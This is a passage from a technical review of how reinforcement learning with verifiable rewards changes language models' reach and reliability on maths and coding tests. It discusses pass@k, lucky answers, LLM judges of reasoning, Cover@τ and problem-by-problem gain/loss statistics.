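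In this experiment, unlike in GRPO, every wrong response received a reward of −1, so training on these problems made the wrong answers the model tried less likely and left more probability for other answers, including any correct ones. A method built on the same idea gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three tests and gained three problems on the 2025 AIME. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder tests, its pass@1 was 37.1%, against 39.6% for GRPO. Choosing training problems this way can therefore prevent most of the loss in coverage, with somewhat lower accuracy, but there is little evidence that it produces large gains.

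*BroRL* adds another explanation for the losses. An update raises the probability of the correct responses in the sample and lowers that of the wrong ones. Correct responses that the model did not sample receive no reward. When the sampled responses earned a positive reward overall, the update takes probability from everything outside the sample, including those correct responses. Larger samples reduce this effect because they leave fewer responses out. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, some correct tokens lost probability when samples were small, but none did when samples were very large. The mathematics covers only a single update and single tokens, so it shows how losses can arise but does not predict their size in a real model.

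The starting model's coverage limits how much improvement any recipe can show. Qwen2.5-7B already reaches 96.2% on MATH-500 with 256 samples, so training can gain at most 19 of the 500 problems and could lose up to 481. AceReason's starting model had much more room to improve on LiveCodeBench. A model pretrained on a lot of mathematics is therefore likely to show sharpening on mathematics tests, while expansion is more likely on unfamiliar puzzles or hard new programming problems. This fits most of the results, but no study here varies starting coverage while keeping the task, model size and training the same.

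### Larger models

The models in these comparisons have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. GURU's results hint that RLVR more readily expands what larger models can reach, but they cover only two sizes, and DAPO-32B's results point in the opposite direction. The *DeepSeek-R1* report favored reinforcement learning for its largest model and distillation for small ones. It based that advice on accuracy, which is weak evidence about coverage.

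In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. These proofs could not have been in the pretraining data, so the systems did not simply recall them, as models may do on tests such as MATH-500. The proofs show that systems trained partly with reinforcement learning can reach solutions no person had found, but not which part of the system made this possible. The pretrained model might have found the same proof with enough samples, or the decisive help might have come from distillation, software tools or many agents working together. A published proof also does not show how many attempts failed.

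To attribute such a result to RLVR, a developer would have to give the pre-RLVR model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. Outside researchers can already make this comparison at a much larger scale on ordinary competition problems. DeepSeek has released the weights of both the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, which it trained from that model with reinforcement learning alone. Sampling 256 responses to each of 30 AIME problems, at 10,000 tokens per response, would take about 77 million tokens per model.

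## Separating reasoned solutions from lucky answers

A verifier that wrongly accepts one response in a thousand hardly affects single-attempt accuracy, but it can greatly inflate measured reach. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but each response has a 0.1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 1,024 responses passes is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or 64%. The model would therefore appear to solve about 64% of such problems.

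An error rate of 0.1% is realistic in competition mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. A lucky answer is more likely when there are fewer possible answers. If a problem has 30 equally likely answers, 32 guesses include the right one 66% of the time, and 128 guesses include it 98.7% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, and a flawed derivation can be more likely than a blind guess to reach the right answer, for instance when two mistakes cancel out.

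Lucky answers can also produce a false crossover. Suppose neither the base model nor the trained model can solve a set of problems, but the base model gives more varied answers and is right by luck 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the trained model. With one attempt per problem, the two models score almost the same, but with 1,024 attempts the base model appears to solve 64% of the problems and the trained model 10%.

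Programs are harder to get right by luck than mathematical answers, although weak unit tests pass some wrong programs. To rule out lucky answers in mathematics, researchers have proposed checking the reasoning as well as the answer, or counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right often enough.

### Reading the solutions by hand

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. The table shows the number of these problems for which they found at least one correct line of reasoning.

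| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

(The base model answered a seventh AIME problem, but its solution skipped too many steps to judge.)

Before the AIME solutions were read, the study removed problems that looked easy to guess. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B answered each problem many times without any reasoning. Problems it got right only occasionally, for example in less than 5% of attempts, were dropped. Problems it often got right were kept, because they are probably easy enough to solve with proper reasoning. This left 18 of the 30 problems, on which the pass@k curves followed much the same pattern as before.

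The filter removes only problems that can be guessed correctly fairly often. If a guess succeeds 0.1% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 direct answers will be wrong and the problem will be kept. The hand checks are convincing for GSM8K, where nearly all the base model's rare successes included a sound solution. Six AIME problems are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, since a result of 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

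### Using a model to check the reasoning

Reading every solution by hand is impractical when each problem has a thousand of them, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts a response as a success only if its answer is right and the judge model approves its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the final answer. The formula is the usual unbiased estimator for pass@k, with the number of right answers replaced by the number of right answers with approved reasoning.

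The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues prompted it to check each solution for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps, then answer yes or no. They ran it three times per solution and reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if any, most or all of the three judgments approved it. Requiring all three lets fewer flawed solutions through. If the judge approved a flawed solution 30% of the time and its judgments were independent, all three would approve it only 2.7% of the time. But a model often repeats its mistake when it rereads the same text, so the real reduction is smaller.

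One study compared DAPO-32B with its pretrained base model, Qwen2.5-32B. When only final answers were graded, the base model caught up on all five tests as k, the number of attempts per problem, grew. When the reasoning also had to pass a check, DAPO-32B stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

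The check made less difference elsewhere. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could solve most problems soundly with enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training on math problems with whole-number answers, since Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers. They also compared Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with the distilled model it was trained from. The two had similar CoT-Pass@k at large k on both AIME exams, so RLVR had mainly made the distilled model more reliable.

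The check rejected, for example, the base model's solution to an AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put its center in the wrong place, yet reached the right answer, 480.

The published paper also lists results for every AIME problem, with 1,024 responses from each model. gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, judged these responses. The table gives the totals across problems.

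| | Base model | DAPO-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, right answer at least once | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| AIME 2024, approved solution at least once | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| AIME 2025, right answer at least once | 23 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| AIME 2025, approved solution at least once | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

When only final answers are graded, the two models solve nearly the same number of problems. When the judge must also approve the reasoning, DAPO-32B solves every problem the base model does, plus 22 more across the two exams. Of those 22, 14 are from the 2025 exam. DAPO-32B produced more than 100 approved solutions for each of seven of these, and five or fewer for each of the other seven. If the judge is right about the first seven, they are clear cases of reinforcement learning expanding what the model can solve in 1,024 attempts.

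On one of those seven, the base model gave the correct final answer 160 times and DAPO-32B 154 times, but the judge approved 136 of DAPO-32B's solutions and none of the base model's.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why RLVR should improve reasoning even though it rewards only the answer. For a given problem, let r be the chance that a response's reasoning is correct. Let α be the chance that a response with correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that one with flawed reasoning does. Their main assumption, which they call the Logic Prior, is that α is greater than β.

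The average reward is then

μ = rα + (1 − r)β

With a large group of responses, and with σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantage is

correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − r)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −r(α − β)/σ

Correct reasoning gets a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one, so an update tends to make correct reasoning more likely. For example, suppose 10% of solutions use correct reasoning (r = 0.1), which reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9), while flawed reasoning reaches it 10% of the time (β = 0.1). The average reward is then 0.18. Correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +1.87 and flawed reasoning −0.21, even though half of the right answers come from flawed reasoning.

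The theorem describes sharpening, because an update can reinforce correct reasoning only where the model already produces some. The proof also considers one training problem at a time, and Wen and colleagues say that it gives no guarantee about other problems. It therefore can't explain how DAPO-32B came to solve AIME problems that its base model apparently could not. Such a gain would require some transfer from the training problems through the shared weights.

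*Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) reports a change of the kind the theorem describes. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, part of the gain from RLVR came from shifting probability among solutions the model could already reach, which raised its success rate at small k.

The theorem also averages over all flawed responses, so particular kinds of flawed response can be exceptions. In the example, any response with the right answer gets an advantage of +2.13, however bad its reasoning, so an unsound shortcut that nearly always gives the right answer will become more common. The AIME counts may include such cases. On one 2024 problem, DAPO-32B gave the right answer 483 times, but the judge approved only one of those solutions.

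Wen and colleagues saw a similar limit when they reproduced DAPO's training. After about 400 steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time. But on the median problem of these, the judge approved the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. GRPO cannot correct the remaining flaws once every response in a group earns the same reward.

### Can the judge detect flawed reasoning?

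The case for expansion on the AIME depends on the judge's verdicts. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its rejections by hand and agreed with them. They also repeated the AIME comparison with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b as judges, and both gave the same overall result. The verdicts of these larger judges correlated at around 0.7 with those of the 8-billion-parameter judge.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence, because they may share a fault. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They took 720 solutions with correct answers, to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and damaged each one in four ways. Three judges then marked every version under the majority rule. The table gives the share each judge approved.

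| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution did not measurably change any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges mostly rejected solutions whose final answer did not match the reasoning, but they approved more of the wrong answers when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. They apparently checked whether the reasoning agreed with the answer more than whether each step was valid. The original judge approved most of the wrong answers in both cases.

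This is a serious problem for the metric, but it doesn't overturn the AIME result. The damaged solutions came from strong recent models, and a single altered number may look like a slip that leaves the argument intact. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used each altered number. The base model's solutions often contain much larger errors, such as treating a rhombus as a square. The Qwen3.6 judge approved only 62% of the correct answers from the older Qwen2.5 models, so it does reject a good deal of reasoning.

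Mistakes by the judge could bias the comparison in either direction. One approval is enough to count a problem as solved, so random mistaken approvals add up over many samples, as lucky answers do. If a model has 27 unsound solutions with the right answer and the judge wrongly approves each with probability 10%, it approves at least one 94% of the time. That would help the base model catch up on problems where it often gets the answer by luck. But if the judge catches obvious errors and misses subtle ones, it favors the trained model, whose errors Wen and colleagues describe as fewer and subtler.

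The gap on the 2025 AIME is therefore probably real but smaller than 23 to 9. People could settle much of the uncertainty by reading the base model's 274 correct-answer responses to the 14 problems where it had no approved solution. Its responses are short, with a median of under 1,000 tokens on the training problems. They would also need to check DAPO-32B's approved solutions, since the audit raises more doubt about approvals than about rejections.

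Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. They fine-tuned the base model on solutions from different stages of RLVR and measured its accuracy on the AIME. Solutions from later stages raised its accuracy more, and those from DAPO-32B brought it to about the same single-attempt accuracy as DAPO-32B. Even among solutions that the judge had rejected, those from later stages raised accuracy more. This suggests that the reasoning improved, but single-attempt accuracy can't show whether the improvement widened the range of problems the model can solve.

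For newer models, checking the reasoning changes the score little. Taşaltı and colleagues compared Pass@64 with CoT-Pass@64 on four sets of competition problems, using Qwen3.6 as the judge. The average difference was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The newer models usually had dozens of correct answers to each problem they solved, and the judge had to approve the reasoning behind only one. Their reasoning may be sounder, or its flaws may be harder for the judge to detect. These results don't show which.

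Token limits can also create a difference. When Gemma 4 was the judge, it ran out of tokens on a third to a half of its judgments of Qwen3.5 solutions, and an unfinished judgment can't count as an approval. For solvers in thinking mode, counting these judgments as approvals would remove up to 93% of the difference found with Gemma 4. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge publish how the judge responds to deliberately damaged solutions, and report the judged score beside plain pass@k at several token limits.

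*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses GPT-4o to translate each response into first-order logic, a formal language for statements and inferences, and to classify the errors. A problem counts as solved if at least one response with the right answer is free of errors. This check is more structured and may make the errors easier to define, but a language model still does both steps.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

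The other remedy, which needs no judge, is a metric called Cover@τ. It measures the share of problems that a model has at least a probability τ of solving. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues proposed it in their 2025 paper *Beyond Pass@k*, not to be confused with the 2026 paper of the same name on the misuse of test cases. If blind guesses succeed 3.3% of the time, setting τ to 5% excludes problems that a model solves only by guessing.

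Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. To see this for one problem, note that the derivative of 1 − (1 − τ)^k with respect to τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1). The expression is zero at τ = 0, so

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, from τ = 0 to p

The upper limit p means that the integral includes only thresholds that the problem meets. Averaging over problems replaces that condition with the share of problems that meet each threshold, which is Cover@τ:

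pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, from τ = 0 to 1

The weights are the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution. When k = 1, every threshold has equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. When k = 256, thresholds below 1% receive 92% of the weight, so lucky answers strongly affect pass@256.

*Beyond Pass@k* illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of answering each problem correctly, while model B is always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, and A has the higher pass@k at every larger k. But Cover@0.8 is zero for A and 50% for B, so a user who needs dependable answers on some problems would prefer B.

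The paper concludes from examples like this that Cover@τ is more informative than pass@k. That is true if pass@k is reported at a single k or over a limited range. But pass@k at *every* k determines the whole distribution of p, and Cover@τ is another way to plot that distribution.

The same is true of real data with n responses per problem. At k = n, only problems with no successes lower the estimated score, so we can calculate their number from it. At k = n − 1, problems with exactly one success also lower the score, each by a known amount, so we can calculate their number too. Repeating this down to k = 1 gives the number of problems with each success count. The Cover@τ curve is computed from the same counts, so it adds no information to a complete set of pass@k estimates, but it makes reliability much easier to see.

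Cover@τ is also harder to estimate without bias. The natural method is to count the problems on which the observed share of right answers, c/n, reaches τ. With 32 responses and τ = 0.2, a problem with p = 0.15 is wrongly counted about 19% of the time. More responses reduce this error, but problems close to the threshold will always be uncertain.

### What Cover@τ shows about RLVR

*Beyond Pass@k* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five RLVR algorithms on problems from two similar collections, Reasoning Gym and OMEGA. In Reasoning Gym, it trained the models on equations and polynomial multiplication and tested them on integration. In OMEGA, it tested them on five kinds of problem, each in a form that differed from the training problems.

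| | Reasoning Gym, pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
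| Unlikeliness | 44.0% | 51.7% | 34.0% | 17.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

KL-Cov restrains updates on the tokens that would otherwise reduce response variety most. Unlikeliness gives extra reward to correct responses that the model had assigned low probability. On Reasoning Gym, GRPO had the highest pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but KL-Cov and PPO solved more problems reliably. On OMEGA, KL-Cov clearly led on every measure.

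The clearest effect of training on OMEGA is greater reliability. The base model solved 1.1% of the problems at least 80% of the time, while each of the five trained models solved at least 11.9% that often. All five algorithms produced smaller gains in the share of problems solved at least 20% of the time. Neither threshold shows whether the base model could occasionally solve the same problems.

A probability task in OMEGA shows both the value of the metric and its limits. The task's ordinary test set has only 30 different answers, and the base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. On the version that differed more from the training problems, the base model was far ahead of the trained models at large k. It also did well on Cover@τ for thresholds below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply once the threshold reached 2.5%.

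*Beyond Pass@k* interprets that drop as evidence that the base model's reach is much narrower than pass@k suggests. Guessing would produce such a drop, but so would sound reasoning that rarely succeeds. A model that properly solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, yet the problem falls below the 2.5% threshold. Telling the two apart requires examining the reasoning, which the paper acknowledges its metric does not do.

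A high threshold therefore measures reliability rather than reach. Everyone in this dispute accepts that RLVR usually makes models more reliable, so a trained model's lead at τ = 0.8 doesn't help decide whether it can solve anything new. A test of reach should set τ only slightly above the success rate of guessing. An experimenter could estimate that rate by asking for answers without reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did for their filter.

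### G-Pass@k and majority voting

An earlier metric combined a reliability threshold with a fixed number of attempts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, defined G-Pass@k as the chance that at least a share τ of k responses is right. If n responses to a problem include c right ones, and m is τk rounded up to a whole number, the estimate for that problem is

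Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from m to c

Each term is the chance that a random choice of k responses contains exactly j right ones. As τ approaches zero, one right response is enough and the formula becomes pass@k. At τ = 1, all k responses must be right. For a problem with p = 0.9, the chance that all 16 of 16 responses are right is 18.5%.

As k grows, the share of correct responses approaches p, so G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ. At finite k, G-Pass@k has a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one. For example, with τ = 0.5 and k = 16, a problem with p = 0.5 adds 0.60 to the number of solved problems under G-Pass@k and 1 under Cover@0.5. G-Pass@k also has an unbiased estimator, which makes it the better choice when responses are limited. Liu and colleagues define a further score, mG-Pass@k, which averages the results for thresholds above 0.5.

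One study drew 48 responses per problem from a range of models and found that scores fell sharply when models had to answer correctly every time or nearly every time. On a small set of Putnam competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, had an 88.4% chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts but only an 11.7% chance of getting all 16 right. The study did not compare models before and after RLVR, so it shows how far reach and reliability can differ but not how training changes them.

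Majority voting also rewards consistency, but when the most common answer wins, the right answer has no fixed threshold to meet. With enough votes, a right answer that appears 20% of the time will win if no wrong answer appears more than 5% of the time, while one that appears 40% of the time will lose to a wrong answer that appears 45% of the time. Only a stricter vote that requires more than half of the responses to be right corresponds to Cover@0.5. Voting filters out scattered guesses, but it also discards most problems with low p and, as Yue and colleagues point out, can miss a correct solution that the model did produce.

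### Combining the two remedies

A researcher can apply a success threshold to approved solutions as well as to right answers. The table does this with Wen and colleagues' counts for the 2025 AIME, which again come from 1,024 responses per problem and the gpt-oss-120b judge. Each entry is a number of problems out of 30.

| Required share of responses | Base, right answers | DAPO-32B, right answers | Base, approved solutions | DAPO-32B, approved solutions |
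|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one response | 23 | 26 | 9 | 23 |
| At least 1% | 12 | 20 | 7 | 16 |
| At least 20% | 2 | 14 | 0 | 11 |
| At least 80% | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

DAPO-32B and its base model nearly tie on right answers, but DAPO-32B leads by eight problems when a problem counts as solved only if the model's success rate reaches 1%. Applying this threshold doesn't require a judge. It is ten times the success rate of a blind guess, so it excludes most lucky answers. It also excludes problems that the base model solves rarely but with sound reasoning, so the threshold alone can't show that reinforcement learning expanded what the model can reach.

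The approved solutions in the first row are the most direct evidence about what a model can reach, but also the most fragile, because seven of DAPO-32B's 23 problems no longer count at the 1% threshold. For each of those seven, the result depends on the judge's verdict on at most five solutions.

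## Counting the problems gained, kept and lost

Two models with the same coverage may solve different problems. Wu and colleagues tested AceReason-7B and the distilled model it started from on 50 questions about correcting typos. Each model solved 12, but only 10 of those were the same. Training had gained two questions and lost two, which the average doesn't show. Researchers find such changes by comparing the models problem by problem.

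### The four counts

Wu and colleagues sort problems into four groups and summarize the counts with four rates. Both models solve the kept problems (P), only the trained model solves the gained ones (E, for expansion), only the base model solves the lost ones (S, for shrinkage), and neither solves the rest (O). Of 3,404 problems, ProRL-1.5B-v2, a later version of ProRL, kept 2,388, gained 48 and lost 175, and neither model solved the other 793.

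| Rate | Formula | ProRL-1.5B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support retention rate (SRR): share of the base model's solved problems that the trained model keeps | P / (P + S) | 2,388 / 2,563 = 93.2% |
| New discovery rate (NDR): share of the trained model's solved problems that are new | E / (P + E) | 48 / 2,436 = 2.0% |
| Support dynamic score (SDS): harmonic mean of SRR and NDR | 2 × SRR × NDR / (SRR + NDR) | 3.9% |
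| Net support change rate (NSCR): gains minus losses, as a share of the problems that either model solves | (E − S) / (P + E + S) | −127 / 2,611 = −4.9% |

SDS is the least useful of the four. It is low whenever few of the trained model's successes are new, which must happen if the base model already solves nearly every problem. A small OLMo model has the highest overall SDS of the eight trained models, 18%, even though it lost more problems than it gained.

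NDR is also hard to interpret alone, because the base model had solved far more problems than it had missed. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 of the 2,563 problems the base model had solved, or 6.8%, and gained 48 of the 841 it had not solved, or 5.7%. In mathematics, it gained 6.6% of the unsolved problems and lost 4.4% of the solved ones. Much of the net loss therefore comes from the large share of test problems that the base model had already solved. These counts leave out the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where some of ProRL's clearest gains occurred.

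### Changes that are only noise

A problem can move between groups even if training didn't change the model's chance of solving it. Suppose both models solve a problem with probability 0.0005 per sample, and each gets 2,048 samples. Each model then has a 64% chance of solving it at least once, so exactly one of them solves it 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 46% of the time. These cases are equally likely to be gains or losses.

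With 8,192 samples per model, this problem would change groups only 3% of the time. But a problem with p = 0.0001 would change groups 49% of the time, so a larger budget only shifts the noise to problems that the model solves less often. An experimenter can measure the noise directly by sampling the base model twice and counting the "gains" and "losses" between the two batches.

Another check is to draw more samples for the problems that changed groups. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) did this for 121 cases in which a trained model solved a physics problem that its base model had got wrong in all eight attempts. With 56 more samples per case, the base model solved 87 of the 121. Another 22 were no longer wins for the trained model alone when Yang regenerated the responses, nine differed only in the form of the answer, and the remaining three involved a real difference in physics.

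Selection also inflates the accuracy measured on newly solved problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that one system had solved at least once in 16 samples and two others had not solved at all. The successful system's accuracy on them was 9.4% in those samples but 3.6% with 256 samples. The first figure was too high because the paper used the same samples to select the problems.

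A loss that persists after resampling can still have a trivial cause. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found 33 problems that a model solved after 50 steps of RLVR but not after 275. With up to 2,048 samples per problem, the later model solved none of them, but it solved each of 33 comparison problems within 64 samples. Chance can't explain that difference. However, the later model had also given no readable answer to any of the 33 lost problems, so it may have stopped following the answer format rather than lost the ability to solve them.

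### Comparing gains with losses

Noise adds gains and losses in equal numbers on average, so an imbalance between them is evidence of a real change. McNemar's exact test uses this fact. It ignores the problems that both models solved or both missed, and treats each remaining problem as a coin toss that lands on "gained" or "lost" with equal probability. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. (It is unrelated to the success probability p.)

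For instance, if training gains one problem and loses eight, the nine changes count as nine tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at most one gain is (1 + 9)/2^9 = 2.0%. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives a p-value of 0.039.

The table applies the test to Wu and colleagues' counts.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
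| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | below 0.0001 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | below 0.0001 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.003 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | below 0.0001 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.011 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 0.14 |
| OVR-7B (mathematics with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 1.0 |

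Every model lost more problems than it gained, but for three of the eight the difference could easily be due to chance. ProRL-1.5B-v2's net loss of 127 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 29, so chance can't explain most of it. OLMo's counts come from only 256 samples per problem, while the other models had at least 1,024.

The test doesn't show why a model lost problems. For the first version of ProRL, 26 of the 163 losses came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model whose answers vary more will guess more facts correctly in 2,048 attempts, so some of these losses may only reflect fewer lucky guesses. The p-value would also be high if a model truly gained 50 problems and truly lost 50, so a high p-value doesn't mean that nothing changed.

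Yue and colleagues list the individual problems solved in two of their comparisons. On the 2024 AIME, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Four losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.125, so this example alone doesn't show that training reduced coverage. In a section of LiveCodeBench, CodeR1-Zero kept 19 problems, gained one and lost four, for a p-value of 0.375. The lists are some evidence that training didn't produce large gains, but weaker evidence that it caused real losses.

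### Supervised training from the same start

Not all training makes a model lose more problems than it gains. Wu and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepMath-103K dataset, once with the RLVR algorithm DAPO and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate written solutions. They drew 256 samples per problem.

| Problem set | SFT, gained | SFT, lost | DAPO, gained | DAPO, lost |
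|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH-500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 97 | 46 | 45 | 110 |

(On the 2024 AIME, SFT gained four problems and lost four, and DAPO had a net gain of one.)

The two totals are nearly the reverse of each other, and chance is very unlikely to explain either. DAPO still did better on several sets when given a single attempt. On MATH-500, its pass@1 was 85.0%, against 78.2% for SFT, but with 256 samples SFT led by 99.0% to 95.2%. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. DeepMath-103K includes solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so the SFT model presumably learned from a much stronger model, while the DAPO model learned only from its own responses.

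### Gains and losses during training

Wu and colleagues also followed a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. The table gives its results on the 675 problems of OlympiadBench.

| Step | Gained | Lost | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 88.0% |
| 30 | 13 | 22 | 86.7% |
| 150 | 10 | 27 | 85.5% |
| 210 | 9 | 44 | 82.8% |
| 300 | 5 | 61 | 79.7% |

The split between problems gained and lost could be due to chance at step 30 (p = 0.18), but not by step 300. Most of the damage came in the second half of training.

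The paper also reports that coverage of the 2025 AIME and Minerva rose before falling below its starting level. The rise was one problem on each set, so it is not evidence of expansion.

### Splitting a gain in pass@1

Pass@1 is the average of p over the problems, so a gain in pass@1 is the average change in p. Grouping the problems by the base model's p shows where the gain came from. Each group contributes its share of the problems times its average change in p. The table gives this breakdown for an invented test of 100 problems.

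| Base model's p | Problems | Trained model's p | Contribution to pass@1, in points | Change in expected number solved in 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.8 | +15.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.3 | +4.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.001 | −0.2 | −14.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 | +0.1 | +9.2 |
| All | 100 | | +18.9 | −4.7 |

Sharpening accounts for slightly more than the whole gain in pass@1, and the ten newly reached problems account for about 0.5% of it, though the trained model would solve about nine of those ten within 256 samples. A newly reached problem usually still has a low p, so it adds little to pass@1 even when it matters for coverage. The 14 lost problems barely lower pass@1 for the same reason.

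With real data, the split is biased toward the trained model. If the base model failed every attempt at a problem, its estimated p is zero, so the trained model can only match or beat it there. Yang corrects for this by computing the net reach, which is the trained model's score on those problems minus the base model's score on problems the trained model failed every time.

Yang also divides the rest of the gain into finishing (giving an answer before the length limit) and reliability (being right once finished). Suppose the base model finishes 80% of its responses and 50% of those are right, so its pass@1 is 40%. The trained model finishes 95% and 60% of those are right, so its pass@1 is 57%. Finishing contributes (0.95 − 0.80) × 0.60 = 9 points and reliability contributes 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 8 points.

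The study compared 20 published RL models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight responses per problem. On 300 physics problems, at the length limits used in training, 1.7 points of the average gain came from finishing more responses, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from net reach. When the starting model already finished nearly all its responses, almost all of the gain came from reliability. Net reach was at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics problem sets.

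Eight samples is a generous test, because a problem with p = 0.05 goes unsolved in eight attempts 66% of the time and could then count as new. Net reach was still small. But a problem counts as beyond the base model only if that model finished all eight responses and got them all wrong. Including problems with unfinished responses would raise ProRL-1.5B-v2's net reach on physics to 6.7 points, though some of those problems may only need a higher length limit.

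*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with simpler categories. It counted a "capability gain" when the model failed a problem in all 16 attempts before training but solved it in a single attempt after, and "self-distillation" when the model could already solve the problem within 16 attempts. Most progress was self-distillation. These categories undercount expansion because they miss problems that go from unsolved in 16 attempts to solved in, say, one attempt out of ten.

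Some of the rise on rarely solved problems appears to come from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studied 249 problems that the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts. Further training tended to help more on problems where the base model more often failed to give a final answer in the required form, though the correlation was modest (0.26). Independent training runs also tended to improve on the same problems, which suggests the gains are not mostly noise.

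### Why ideal reward training loses nothing

The losses need an explanation, because an ideal form of reward training would not cause any. For one problem, let q(y) be the base model's probability of giving response y, and let R(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 otherwise. Ideal training chooses the new distribution π that maximizes

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ q)

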